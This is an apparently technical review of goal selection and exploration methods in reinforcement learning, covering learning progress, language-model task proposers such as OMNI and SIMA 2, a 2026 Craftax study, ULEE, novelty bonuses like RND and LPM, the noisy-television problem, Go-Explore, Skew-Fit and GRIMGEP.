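Learning progress accounted for most of the improvement over random choice by screening out the impossible tasks. The filter helped the agent learn more tasks of both kinds, even though it hardly practised the dull ones. For example, an agent that can make a pickaxe has usually collected plenty of wood along the way. In BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks made from sequences of instructions, the median numbers of tasks learned were 1, 4 and 8.

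The experimenters decided in advance which tasks were dull, and created those tasks by repeating the interesting ones. The language model's judgements worked nearly as well as the experimenters' labels. The model also handled synonyms ("gather wood" for "collect wood") and combinations of existing tasks. These results show that it can recognise redundant tasks, but they are weaker evidence that it can judge which of two quite different skills will be more useful later.

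Zhang and colleagues expect any measure of interest to develop faults once a system optimises for it, and suggest correcting the model with human feedback. OMNI also has to test the agent on its tasks throughout training, which MAGELLAN was designed to avoid. Combining MAGELLAN's predictions with OMNI's filter could address both problems.

### Systems that write their own tasks

MAGELLAN selects goals from a given set and does not invent them. The experimenters sampled the goals before training, and Little-Zoo determined whether the agent had reached them.

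In a second version of OMNI, set in a simulated kitchen called AI2-THOR, GPT-4 proposed new tasks and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had completed them. The agent chose among the growing list by learning progress. It learned a median of 13 tasks to a success rate of at least 60%, compared with 2 when the program added randomly generated tasks instead. The random tasks could require up to ten conditions in sequence, so most were too hard. The experimenters also tested each agent only on tasks that its own method had produced, which favours a method that proposes easier ones. A successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), has a language model write code for the environment as well, and compares each new task with the most similar ones in an archive before accepting it.

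*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) applied a similar approach to commercial video games. Its agent is built on Google's Gemini model and plays through a keyboard and mouse. So that it can practise without human demonstrations, one Gemini model proposes tasks that seem achievable from the current situation, and another scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100. The agent then trains on the scored attempts.

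In the survival game ASKA, which was not part of its original training, SIMA 2 first practised a fixed set of tasks. It initially scored above the success threshold of 50 on less than a quarter of them, and eventually on all of them. Gemini supplied both the training signal and these scores, so part of the increase could come from learning what Gemini scores highly. In a second experiment, Gemini also chose the tasks, focusing practice on weak skills such as using the crafting menu. There is better evidence that the agent learned something useful here, because when people then guided it through the game by hand, it got much further than before and built a shelter within an hour.

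The SIMA Team write that the task setter could also track performance and favour tasks likely to bring learning progress, but their experiments do not measure the effect. The engineers had told the task setter to concentrate on skills that advance the game, so the agent's practice still served a purpose chosen by people.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, gave one language model the jobs of writing programming problems and solving them. Each problem involves a program, an input and an output. The model has to work out one of the three from information about the others, and running the code in Python shows whether its answer is right. To set a problem's value, the model tries it *n* times. If $\bar r$ is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward for proposing the problem is

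$$r_{propose} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Zhao and colleagues describe their model as proposing tasks that maximise its learning progress, but this reward measures difficulty at a single moment. It never compares the model's current success rate with an earlier one. It also favours harder problems than a rule that peaks at a success rate of one half. If the true chance of success is *p*, the average reward is

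$$(1-p) - (1-p)^n$$

The second term removes the reward when every attempt fails. With eight attempts, the average reward is highest, at about 0.65, when the model solves the problem roughly a quarter of the time. A problem it solves half the time gives a reward of about 0.50, and so would guessing the result of a coin toss.

The system nevertheless improved without any problems written by people. Training two models with seven billion parameters on programming problems they wrote themselves raised their average scores on mathematics tests by 10.9 and 15.2 points. These gains come from the whole system, including Python's reliable checking, so they are only weak evidence for this way of rewarding the proposer.

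## When past progress is a poor guide: 256 goals in Craftax, 2026

The progress-based methods described so far practise the goals on which the agent has recently changed most. In an analysis from October 2026, Pappalardo and colleagues gave three conditions under which this is the best choice, but real learning agents break most of them. They also argued that recent progress can be a poor estimate of what more practice would bring, and tested a remedy in Craftax, a survival game in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights its way down through nine floors.

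### When the fastest-improving goal is the right one

Pappalardo and colleagues treat training as a series of rounds. In each round the goal chooser picks a goal, the agent practises it, and the agent's success rates change. The aim is to end with the highest total success rate, with each goal *g* weighted by its importance, $w(g)$. The final total is the starting total plus the progress made in every round, so maximising the final total is the same as maximising the summed progress.

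Picking the goal with the highest expected progress in each round is optimal if three things are true:

- All goals are equally important.
- Practising one goal has no immediate effect on success at the others.
- Practising a goal does not change how much progress later practice can bring.

Without these conditions, the best goal to practise next is the one with the highest value of

$$V(g) = w(g)\,\Delta(g\mid g) \;+\; \sum_{g'\neq g} w(g')\,\Delta(g'\mid g) \;+\; F(g)$$

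Here $\Delta(g'\mid g)$ is the expected change in the success rate at goal *g′* after one round of practice at goal *g*. $F(g)$ is the weighted progress the agent can expect in all later rounds if it practises *g* now and the chooser makes the best possible choices afterwards.

In Craftax, for example, the agent needs wood to make a crafting table and a pickaxe, a pickaxe to mine stone, and stone to place a furnace. The table shows invented values, in percentage points, for an agent that can't do any of these things reliably. All goals are equally important.

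| Goal to practise now | Direct progress | Immediate effect on other goals | Progress in later rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See a cow | 5 | 0 | 20 | 25 |
| Have at least 4 wood | 3 | 2 | 24 | 29 |
| Place a furnace | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

A chooser that follows direct progress sends the agent to look for cows. Gathering wood is more useful, because an agent that gets better at finding trees immediately gets better at making crafting tables too. It will also start to make pickaxes by accident, so practising with pickaxes will begin to help in later rounds.

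If only the furnace matters, wood and cows both have a weight of zero, so direct progress on them earns no credit. Gathering wood is then worthwhile only for its effect on the furnace, which comes mostly in later rounds. A chooser that measures only direct progress on the furnace has no basis for choosing wood over cows.

Unequal importance is the easiest of these problems to fix, because the chooser can multiply each goal's progress by its weight. It is much harder to estimate how practising one goal affects the others. Such effects are common when one network serves every goal, as in CURIOUS, where practising one skill could damage another. They can also be useful, as when the humanoid robot discovered the ball by practising with a joystick.

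The condition on later practice is stricter than necessary. Taken literally, it rules out even a learning curve that flattens as the agent approaches mastery. If goals do not affect one another and their curves only flatten, choosing the fastest progress is still optimal, because each goal's largest gains come first. The rule can fail when a goal is slow to start. Suppose ten rounds remain, and one goal gains 2 points per round while another gains nothing for four rounds and then 10 points per round. Following the fastest progress yields 20 points in total, but persisting with the slow starter yields 60. *On the Statistical Benefits of Curriculum Learning* (2021) similarly notes that no theory guarantees that always taking the largest immediate gain produces the best curriculum.

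### How chance looks like progress

Even where the fastest-improving goal is the right one to practise, the chooser cannot observe future progress, so it has to identify that goal from past progress. *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017) describes the ideal case, in which a goal's share of practice follows the slope of its learning curve. Practice moves to each new goal as the agent starts to improve at it, and is spread evenly again once every curve is flat. But the chooser has to estimate these slopes from noisy scores.

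As the coin toss in the opening section showed, chance alone can produce absolute learning progress (ALP). If *p* is the true success rate (0.5 for the coin) and *n* the number of attempts in each window (20 in that example), the difference between the two windows' success rates has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{20}} \approx 0.16$$

The average absolute value of such a difference is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, so the expected ALP is about 0.13 even though the agent is learning nothing. A goal whose true success rate has risen from 50% to 55% also has an expected ALP of about 0.13, so the chooser can hardly distinguish the two goals.

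The bias adds up when there are many such goals. Suppose success on nine goals is pure chance, while the agent is improving quickly on a tenth goal, from 30% to 55%. The nine have a combined ALP of about 1.13 and the tenth has about 0.25, so the only goal on which the agent is learning gets less than a fifth of the practice that the chooser allocates by progress.

Plain learning progress (LP) reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. After the chooser sets a chance goal's negative values to zero, the positive half remains, with an average of about 0.06. Longer windows help slowly, because halving the false progress takes four times as many attempts.

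Pappalardo and colleagues fit a line through up to seven recent success rates for each goal and use its slope as LP, so that LP depends less on any single result. They also weight each goal by the square root of its ALP, so a goal with four times the ALP of another gets only twice the weight. This limits the effect of a chance spike, but gives a larger share to goals with only a little false progress. A goal the chooser has not picked recently keeps its last estimate, however old.

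### Two agents that could not read their own progress

The noise can come from another agent. In *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments*, Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues (2022) put two agents in a simulated room with six landmarks on its walls. Each agent chose its own goal and did not know the other's. Six of the 21 goals required an agent to reach a particular landmark. The other 15 were cooperative goals, which required the agents to reach two landmarks between them.

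In most of the experiments, the agents chose goals at random. Nisioti and colleagues also tried the ALP rule from CURIOUS, hoping that each agent would start with the easy individual goals and move on to the cooperative ones at about the same time as its partner. The agents did not follow this order. The LP estimates were so noisy that the agents still chose goals almost at random, and they performed no better than with random choice.

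An agent's success at a cooperative goal depends on its partner's skill and goal. If an agent wants the red and blue landmarks covered while its partner is heading for the green one, the attempt will probably fail however well the agent acts. When both agents choose goals uniformly, the partner's goal shares no landmark with a given cooperative goal in 10 cases out of 21. The agent sees only the failure, so its record for that goal looks largely random. For individual goals, the LP curves resembled those of CURIOUS.

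Some of the noise may also arise because these agents measured competence from the results of their ordinary practice. CURIOUS instead ran separate tests without exploratory noise.

For cooperative goals, agreeing on what to practise helped, but using each agent's measure of its own progress did not. When the experimenters gave both agents the same goal in every training episode, the average reward in later tests was 0.92, compared with 0.83 for agents that chose independently. Pairs that learned to coordinate by themselves scored 0.91. Before each episode, one agent chose a goal and sent a message, which the other used to choose its own goal. The messages had no meaning at first, and each agent learned to use them from its own rewards.

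### Asking a language model which goals lead to others

Even an accurate record of progress cannot show which unreached goals the agent could soon learn. MAGELLAN's agent had this problem in Little-Zoo. Pappalardo and colleagues use a language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, to estimate which goals those are. Before training, they give the model a description of Craftax, the 256 goals and the learning agent, and ask it two kinds of question.

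One is whether getting better at a goal would help with another, either immediately or by making later practice more productive. The model considers all 65,280 ordered pairs of goals, five times over, with the goals in a different order each time. The strength of a link, *C*, is the share of the five passes in which the model included it. During training, the chooser uses these links to calculate what Pappalardo and colleagues call a goal's downstream potential:

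$$D(g) = \sum_{t\neq g} w(t)\,\max_{\text{paths } g\to t}\ \prod_{\text{links}} 0.3\,C$$

Each path has at most two links, and only goals with a success rate below 90% count as destinations. Suppose only the furnace matters, and the model links the pickaxe to the furnace in all five passes, wood to the pickaxe in four, and wood to the furnace in two. The pickaxe has a potential of 0.3. For wood, the direct path gives 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, and the path through the pickaxe gives 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 1 ≈ 0.07. Wood's potential is the larger of the two, 0.12.

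The chooser puts this potential and the goal's own importance on a comparable scale, adds them, and multiplies the sum by the square root of ALP. Progress on wood can therefore lead the agent to practise it even if only the furnace matters.

The chooser also estimates whether a goal is ready for direct practice. For each goal, the model either marks it as one an untrained agent could start on or lists up to three other goals that the agent should be able to achieve first. The chooser averages the agent's current success rates on those goals to get a readiness score. If the model lists only "have at least 32 wood" as preparation for 64 wood, and the agent achieves 32 wood in 60% of its attempts, the readiness score for 64 wood is 0.6. This score can direct practice to a goal before the agent has ever reached it. The chooser uses it only while the agent's success rate on the goal is 5% or less.

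The full method allocates 80% of practice by progress and downstream potential, 10% by readiness and 10% uniformly. It does not query the language model again during training, so it adapts only through the agent's measured success rates. It does not account for harmful effects between goals, such as forgetting.

This goes further than OMNI, which asked a language model whether each task was interesting in itself but not what practising it would make possible.

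### Four target goals

The learner is a goal-conditioned network with about 6 million parameters, trained from scratch. It receives the game's observations and a numerical encoding of the goal's text, and it earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. An episode ends when the learner reaches the goal or after 4,096 steps. In each round, the chooser picks 64 goals and assigns each one to eight copies of the game.

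In the first set of experiments, only one target goal counted, and the other 255 were available as preparation. Every method that chose among goals used at least four of its 64 picks on the target. Each method had five runs of about 1.5 billion steps, each with a different random seed. The table gives the average success rate at the end.

| Target | Target only | ALP | ALP with language-model estimates |
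|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the Dungeon, the floor below the start | 0% | 2% | 44% |
| Have at least 64 wood | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Place a furnace | 0% | 0% | 79% |

The fourth target was to defeat a skeleton. ALP and the full method both ended at around 67% success, but the full method reached 50% earlier in every pair of runs. Practising only this goal produced no success, much as practising only with the ball had failed for the humanoid robot.

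These results exaggerate ALP's weakness. All the weight was on the target, so the ALP chooser ignored progress on wood or pickaxes and chose among the other 255 goals at random. Pappalardo and colleagues ran ALP again with half the weight on the target and half spread over the other goals. This sped up learning to defeat skeletons, though the full method was still faster. ALP did worse than before at reaching the Dungeon and still never placed a furnace or collected 64 wood. So following progress on all the goals was not enough, and the agent also needed information about which progress would help with the target.

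Most of the benefit came from downstream potential. Without it, no method had any success with the furnace or 64 wood at the end of training. Adding readiness scores to downstream potential made the agent improve sooner on three targets but later on the furnace, and the early gains did not always lead to higher final scores.

The best run on 64 wood shows how downstream potential works. Before the agent had ever collected 64 wood, the chooser gave much of the practice to smaller amounts. As the agent became reliable at those, practice shifted towards the full 64. This could look like persistence with a distant goal, but the experimenters had set the goal and the language model had supplied the links.

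Accurate links may matter less than these results suggest. When the experimenters shuffled the goals in the graph of links, so that a link from wood to pickaxes might now run from snails to rubies, some of the benefit remained. In the successful runs for the Dungeon and the furnace, the shuffled graphs still happened to favour a useful preparation, such as approaching the ladder or getting a wooden pickaxe. This suggests that the method tolerates a lot of error as long as it directs enough practice to one goal that leads to the target.

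Longer chains of preparation seemed to help with the Dungeon. When the chooser used only direct links, the agent started faster but finished at 16%. With paths of up to two links it finished at 44%, and with up to three at 54%. But the last two figures had standard deviations of about 27 percentage points over five runs, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

The choice of targets also limits what one can conclude. Pappalardo and colleagues picked candidates that looked hard but learnable, tried several methods on each, and kept those on which at least one method had some success. They dropped two, seeing an orc soldier and making a stone sword, because every method failed. They also included the trial runs in the five-run averages. The results on the four targets therefore show that language-model estimates can make a large difference, but not how often they would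 for goals chosen at random.

### All 256 goals

The second set of experiments gave every goal equal weight and ran for about 3 billion steps. The ALP chooser could follow progress wherever it appeared, and it did better than both uniform choice and intermediate-difficulty selection, which picked goals with a success rate between 10% and 90%, the same limits as Goal GAN. This is one of the few direct comparisons between progress and difficulty that kept the rest of the learner the same. The comparison slightly favours ALP, because the researchers had tuned the shared settings using the ALP method.

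With the language-model estimates, the basic learner improved somewhat faster early in training but finished at about the same level as with ALP alone, with an average success rate of around 13%. It also learned much the same skills under both methods. About 94% of the goals it achieved with one method, it also achieved with the other.

Pappalardo and colleagues then tested a learner that could use skills it already had. While pursuing one goal, it could choose to act for 32 steps as if it were pursuing another, if it already succeeded at that other goal at least a third of the time. For example, an agent trying to place a furnace could use its skill for collecting stone, then go back to trying to place the furnace.

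The estimates helped this learner more, and the advantage lasted until the end of training. The average success rate was 31.3% with them and 25.5% with ALP alone. The agent had at least some success on 41.3% of the goals (about 106) with the estimates, compared with 31.6% (about 81) without them. Predicting which skills will be useful should help more when an agent can use a learned skill directly in other tasks. Pappalardo and colleagues likewise suggest that the value of the estimates depends on how learning carries over between goals.

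The language model had an unusual amount of help, because its instructions included the game's recipes, the layout of all nine floors and the abilities of the creatures on them. The experiments show that a model given this information can predict useful links between goals, but not how well it would do in an environment that nobody has described, where an agent that explores for itself would be most valuable.

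### Judging a goal after the agent has had time to adapt

An agent can also estimate for itself which goals it is ready to learn. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, January 2026) proposed judging a self-imposed goal by how well the agent does after several attempts at it. Goal GAN and similar methods judge a goal by the agent's immediate performance, which can make a goal look impossible even if the agent would master it after a little practice.

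The method, called ULEE, gives the agent *H* consecutive episodes at a goal and ignores all but the last *K* when it calculates the goal's difficulty:

$$d(g) = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=H-K+1}^{H} P(\text{success in episode } j)$$

The experiments estimated difficulty from the last five episodes. If an agent always fails its first attempts at a goal but succeeds in four of those five episodes, the estimated difficulty is 0.2. A measure based on first attempts would give 1.0, and the goal would be rejected as too hard.

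The agent adapts during these episodes without changing its network's weights. Its policy receives a record of recent observations, actions and rewards, so it can repeat what worked and try something else after a failure. Unlike a goal-conditioned policy, it is not given the goal as input and has to discover it from the rewards. This prepares the agent for tests in which the goal is unknown or the agent has no way to represent the goal.

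Each round of training has four stages:

1. A separate goal-search policy explores the environment and collects states as candidate goals. It earns more reward for finding goals that are likely to be difficult, rather like Alice in asymmetric self-play.
2. A network predicts the difficulty of each candidate from the results of recent goals. This avoids having to run a full series of episodes for every candidate.
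3. The program picks at random among candidates with a predicted difficulty between 0.1 and 0.9.
4. The agent practises the chosen goal, and the result becomes training data for the difficulty predictor.

Pappalardo tested ULEE in XLand-MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds where the rules for how objects change or combine differ from world to world. The agent trained for 5 billion steps without outside rewards, in four runs per method, and then faced unfamiliar tasks. Within 20 episodes, it reached more than twice as many of the test goals as an agent trained with DIAYN or one that moved at random. Its average reward per episode kept rising over the 30 episodes it had with each task, as much as tripling by the end.

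Another version of ULEE estimated difficulty from the agent's immediate performance instead of its performance after adaptation. The advantage of judging goals after adaptation grew as the test worlds became harder. This makes sense, because harder worlds have more goals that the agent can learn but cannot reach at first. Even so, the agent earned no reward on 60% of the tasks in two of the three sets of test worlds.

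What the agent learned also depended on how Pappalardo defined a goal. By default, a goal was a count of how many of each object should be in the grid. In another version, it was an exact arrangement of the grid, including the agent's position. Pappalardo tried both versions on standard MiniGrid tasks, which have different room layouts. On a task that involved unlocking a door, the agent trained on object counts scored 0.75 and the one trained on exact arrangements scored 0.02. In a large empty room, where the agent only had to reach a square, the agent trained on object counts averaged 0.23 and the other averaged 0.53, though results varied widely between runs.

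Unlike past progress, ULEE's measure can identify a goal that the agent has never practised but could soon learn. But it still measures difficulty at one stage of training, so the program, like Goal GAN, would keep choosing a goal whose outcome depends on a coin toss. Pappalardo did not compare the method with one that follows learning progress.

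## Agents that seek novelty, and a direct test against learning progress

Many exploration methods in reinforcement learning give the agent a bonus for reaching states that are rare or hard to predict, without using goals. The reward at step *t* becomes $r_t = e_t + i_t$, where $e_t$ is the outside reward (possibly zero) and $i_t$ is the bonus.

### Three ways to measure novelty

The simplest bonus depends on how often the agent has visited a state. If $n(s)$ is the number of visits to state *s* so far, common choices are

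$$i = \frac{1}{n(s)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n(s)}}$$

On the hundredth visit, these give 0.01 and 0.1. Counting works in a small grid world, but a camera rarely records exactly the same image twice, so almost every state would have a count of one. Pseudo-counts avoid this problem by using a model of how common similar states have been.

A second kind of bonus is the error the agent makes in predicting what happens next:

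$$i_t = \lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the observation, $a_t$ the action, φ a compact description of an observation, and *f* a network that predicts this description. The error is usually large where the agent has little experience. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on this bonus alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. Depending on the choice of φ, the agents outscored random play in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, although they never received the score as a reward. The researchers suggest that such agents do well because designers build games to keep showing players something new.

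Some of the same researchers then introduced random network distillation (RND), which uses an artificial prediction problem. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, give one network, the target, random weights that never change. A second network, the predictor, trains on the agent's observations to reproduce the target's output. The bonus is the predictor's error:

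$$i(x) = \lVert \hat f(x;\theta) - f(x) \rVert^2$$

In this formula, *f* is the target, $\hat f$ the predictor and θ the predictor's weights. The target's output has no meaning, but the predictor copies it well for familiar observations and badly for unfamiliar ones, so the error works as a measure of novelty. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) modifies this method by drawing the target's output from a normal distribution to make the bonus more consistent.

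RND did well in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. The average score was 8,152 with RND, 2,497 with no bonus, and 400 with a bonus for failing to predict the next observation. The average human score is 4,753.

### The noisy television

The score of 400 is a sign of a general problem with prediction error. Burda and colleagues list four reasons a prediction can be wrong, and only the first indicates novelty. The model may have seen little similar data, the outcome may be random, the model may lack the necessary information or capacity, or training may have failed to find a good solution.

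The standard illustration is a television that shows random pictures. Burda and colleagues tested its effect in a simulated maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. It never found the goal with this reward alone, but it usually learned to reach it every time when it also received a bonus for prediction error. The experimenters then added a television and an action that changed the channel at random. Learning became drastically slower, although some agents did learn to reach the goal consistently after long enough training.

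Suppose each change of channel produces a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5. The agent therefore earns a bonus of 0.25 for every change of channel, however long it trains. The bonus for walking around the maze shrinks as the model learns what the rooms look like, so the television eventually gives the most reward. A weak model or missing information can have the same effect even without true randomness.

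The Atari agent that scored 400 was drawn to randomness in its game, just as an agent can be drawn to the television. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so near a doorway the agent couldn't predict whether one more step would take it into the next room. It ended up going back and forth between two rooms.

RND avoids this problem because the target always gives the same output for the same image. But RND can still reward the agent for watching unfamiliar pictures on a television until the predictor is accurate on such pictures in general. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) instead estimates how much of the prediction error is due to chance and subtracts it. The oldest remedy is Schmidhuber's, which rewards the agent when its predictions improve. Burda and colleagues accept that this would work but object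 that measuring improvement takes too much computation.

### Losing the way back

Another objection applies even in a perfectly predictable world. *Go-Explore* (2019) argues that agents following a bonus can lose track of promising areas, a failure known as detachment. For example, an agent might start between two long corridors, explore the first third of the left one and use up the bonus there. If it then happens to enter the right corridor, it finds plenty of fresh bonus and follows it to the end. Most of the left corridor is still unexplored, but the stretch leading to it no longer gives any bonus, and the agent may have forgotten how to get through it. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) also attributes detachment to a distant bonus combined with forgetting.

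In a related failure, called derailment, the agent tries to return to a promising state but its own exploration prevents it from getting there. Most algorithms mix random actions into the whole episode, including the return. If the return takes 100 exact steps and each has a 5% chance of going wrong, the agent arrives only 0.6% of the time.

Go-Explore keeps an archive of states and separates returning from exploring:

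1. Choose a state from the archive.
2. Return to it without exploring on the way.
3. Explore from there, for example with random actions.
4. Group similar states into cells, and store any state that belongs to a new cell along with the route to it.

In the Atari experiments, a cell was a heavily shrunken version of the game's image. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) reports an average score of 43,791 in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with a previous best of 11,618. In Pitfall, where earlier methods had scored nothing under the same rules, Go-Explore averaged 6,954. These agents returned to a stored state by reloading a saved copy of the game, which a physical robot cannot do. A later stage trained a policy on the best routes. The paper also describes a version that uses a goal-conditioned policy to return to stored states instead of reloading them.

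There is better evidence for derailment than for detachment. In another experiment, a simulated robot arm had to put an object on one of four shelves. Go-Explore soon found ways to reach all four. An agent with a count bonus based on the same cells found no reward in a billion frames, 50 times as much experience as Go-Explore's exploration needed. It received bonuses for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably, which Ecoffet and colleagues attribute to derailment. The original account of detachment used a hypothetical example, and Go-Explore's success does not show how much detachment matters on its own, because the method addresses both problems.

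*First Go, then Post-Explore* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2022) tested one part of the method separately by switching exploration after reaching a goal on or off within the same algorithm, using agents that set their own goals. Agents that explored from the goal reached more varied states. This fits the text-world result in which random actions after an attempt raised an agent's score.

### States or goals, novelty or progress

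The noisy television and detachment, often cited together as reasons to prefer learning progress, concern different design choices. The television is a problem with the signal, since a measure of novelty can stay high where there is nothing to learn. Detachment arises because the agent follows a reward from state to state and cannot choose to return to an earlier one. Go-Explore solves detachment by choosing places to return to, but it still seeks novelty, so a television that kept producing new cells could fill its archive.

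These methods either reward states or choose goals, and they use either novelty or learning progress to do so. RND rewards states for novelty, while Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), from *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025), rewards them for progress. *Skew-Fit* (Pong, Dalal and colleagues, 2019) chooses goals by novelty, and CURIOUS chooses them by progress.

| Method | What the signal applies to | Signal | How the method measures it |
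|---|---|---|---|
| RND | States | Novelty | Error in copying a fixed random network |
| LPM | States | Progress | Fall in the error of a model of the world |
| Skew-Fit | Goals | Novelty | How improbable a state is, given those seen so far |
| CURIOUS | Goals | Progress | Change in success rate on a module |

Comparing RND with CURIOUS would therefore change two things at once. If CURIOUS did better, the reason could be its goals, its use of learning progress, or both. To test progress against novelty, researchers have to compare methods within the same half of the table.

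### Progress in a model of the world

LPM makes the older idea of rewarding better predictions work with images. It has a dynamics model, which predicts the next observation, and an error model, which estimates how wrong the previous version of the dynamics model would have been. The reward is

$$r_t = g(o_t, a_t) - \varepsilon_t$$

where $g$ is the error model's estimate and $\varepsilon_t$ is the current model's error, both as logarithms of the mean squared error. If the squared error falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.39. For the random channel in the example above, the error is 0.25 before and after training, so the reward is zero. Like plain learning progress, this reward keeps its sign, so the effects of chance cancel out on average.

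In a simple test with images of handwritten digits, a 0 was always followed by the same 0, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. LPM's reward for both cases fell to zero after about 150 training steps. The method that subtracts chance took about 400 steps, and until then it rewarded the two cases differently, which could attract an agent to the random digits.

Hou and colleagues also compared LPM with six other bonuses in MountainCar, a simulation of a car on a hillside. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra action that froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. The table shows the percentage of 100 combinations of position and speed that the agent visited, averaged over five runs.

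| Basis of the bonus | No noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in prediction (LPM) | 77 | 67 |
| Disagreement among several models | 91 | 61 |
| Prediction error (inverse dynamics features) | 91 | 13 |
| Dissimilarity to other states (EME) | 89 | 32 |
| Time needed to get there from earlier states (EDT) | 82 | 54 |
| RND | 46 | 28 |
| Prediction error minus estimated chance | 33 | 13 |

Without noise, four of the six other bonuses led to more exploration than LPM, including the one that rewards prediction error directly. If everything in the environment is learnable, a high error is a good sign of what the agent hasn't learned yet, and waiting for evidence of improvement may slow it down. With noise, LPM ranked first and its exploration fell the least. But its lead over the bonus for disagreement among models was well within the variation between runs, so this experiment doesn't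 show that an agent has to measure progress to cope with noise.

The results from a three-room maze with camera images were similar. LPM visited the most states both when one wall showed random pixels and when standing idle produced a random picture. Hou and colleagues write that it also led in the noise-free maze, but they report 1,276 states for EDT there and their figures imply about 1,269 for LPM, so the two were practically level. On three Atari games, each tested with and without noise, LPM scored highest in four of the six cases. All of these tests come from the group that developed LPM. They also concern rewards for states, so they cannot settle how an agent should choose goals.

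### Skew-Fit chooses goals from rare states

Skew-Fit addresses a problem with using images as goals for a robot meant to practise every possible situation. If the robot drew its goals uniformly from all arrangements of pixels, most would show nothing that could happen, and the possible ones aren't known in advance. The robot can reuse images it has already recorded, but most of these show ordinary situations, such as a closed door.

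Pong and colleagues therefore give rare images more weight. A generative model estimates $q(s)$, the probability of each recorded state, and Skew-Fit resamples the recorded states using the weights

$$w(s) = q(s)^{\alpha}, \qquad -1 \le \alpha < 0$$

Suppose a door is closed in 90% of the robot's recorded states and open in 10%, and treat each of these as a single state. If the model's estimates are accurate and α = −1, the closed door has a weight of 1/0.9 and the open door 1/0.1. Multiplying each weight by how often the state occurs gives 1 in both cases, so half of the resampled images show an open door. With α = −0.5, the share is 25%, and with α = 0 it would stay at 10%. Values near −1 spread goals out faster but make the result depend more on the model's estimates for rare states, which are the least reliable.

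The robot draws its goals from the resampled images or from a new generative model trained on them. Practising with open doors produces more images of open doors, so the next round starts from a wider range of states. Pong and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and with unlimited samples, the goals approach a uniform spread over all states that can occur. They report that a physical robot learned to open a door in about five hours, using camera images and no reward designed for the task.

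Uniform coverage is a reasonable aim if the robot can bring about every state it sees. A television with thousands of random pictures adds thousands of states, and uniform coverage would give each one as much practice as an open door. Pong and colleagues' full objective also rewards reaching goals reliably, which the agent can't do when the goal is a particular random picture. But only the policy's training uses that part of the objective. The weights depend only on a state's rarity, so repeated failure at a goal does not make the agent less likely to choose it.

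### Adding progress to novelty

*GRIMGEP* (Kovač, Laversanne-Finot and Oudeyer, 2020) tests whether learning progress can correct this fault. It takes agents that choose goals by novelty, adds a step that chooses a group of goals by learning progress, and compares the modified agents with the originals in an environment with a television. The policy's learning algorithm is the same in each pair, so this is much closer to a controlled test than a comparison between unrelated systems.

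The agent's goals are images it has already seen. It chooses the next one as follows:

1. Cluster the images. A network pre-trained to detect objects turns each image into a list of numbers, and a Gaussian mixture model groups similar lists.
2. Measure progress. The agent calculates each cluster's ALP from older and newer results, much as SAGG-RIAC did for regions.
3. Choose a cluster, by ALP in 80% of cases and uniformly in the rest.
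4. Choose a goal within that cluster by novelty, using the original method.

The agent scores each attempt by the distance between the goal and its final view on a map that a neural network learns during training. Changes in this map could look like progress by the agent, so GRIMGEP rescores all past attempts with the latest map to make older and newer results comparable.

The main environment had three rooms and 14 objects. The agent started facing a clock, in a room with a television it could switch on. The screen then showed one of 50,000 photographs at random and had a 10% chance of changing at every step, so a goal that showed a particular photograph was almost impossible to reach. The agent had to explore a gallery and an office to get away from the television.

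Kovač and colleagues tested two novelty-based methods, Skew-Fit (with two values of α) and CountBased. CountBased shrank each image to 3 by 3 pixels with few colours, counted how often each result had occurred, and favoured the rare ones. After training, the researchers gave the agents 20 goal images that together showed every object except the television. The table shows how well the objects in the agent's final view matched those in the goal, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over 15 runs.

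| Method | Score, novelty only | Score, with GRIMGEP | TV goals, novelty only | TV goals, with GRIMGEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CountBased | 0.15 | 0.48 | 80% | 10% |
| Skew-Fit, α = −0.25 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 45% | 10% |
| Skew-Fit, α = −0.75 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 23% | 15% |

All the improvements were statistically significant. CountBased and the milder version of Skew-Fit also got worse during training as they kept choosing television goals, which suggests they were forgetting skills they no longer practised. The stronger version of Skew-Fit eventually stopped favouring the television, but having focused on it early in training still lowered its final score.

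Kovač and colleagues also ran GRIMGEP with CountBased while choosing clusters uniformly rather than by learning progress, and this agent did not choose too many television goals either. Grouping the images was apparently enough to prevent that, because thousands of different photographs could no longer each attract practice separately. But many of the agent's clusters showed the clock in front of its starting position, so it spent much of its practice there and rarely went further. Choosing clusters by progress led it into the gallery and the office, and its score rose. In this experiment, progress therefore helped mostly by moving the agent on from what it had already learned.

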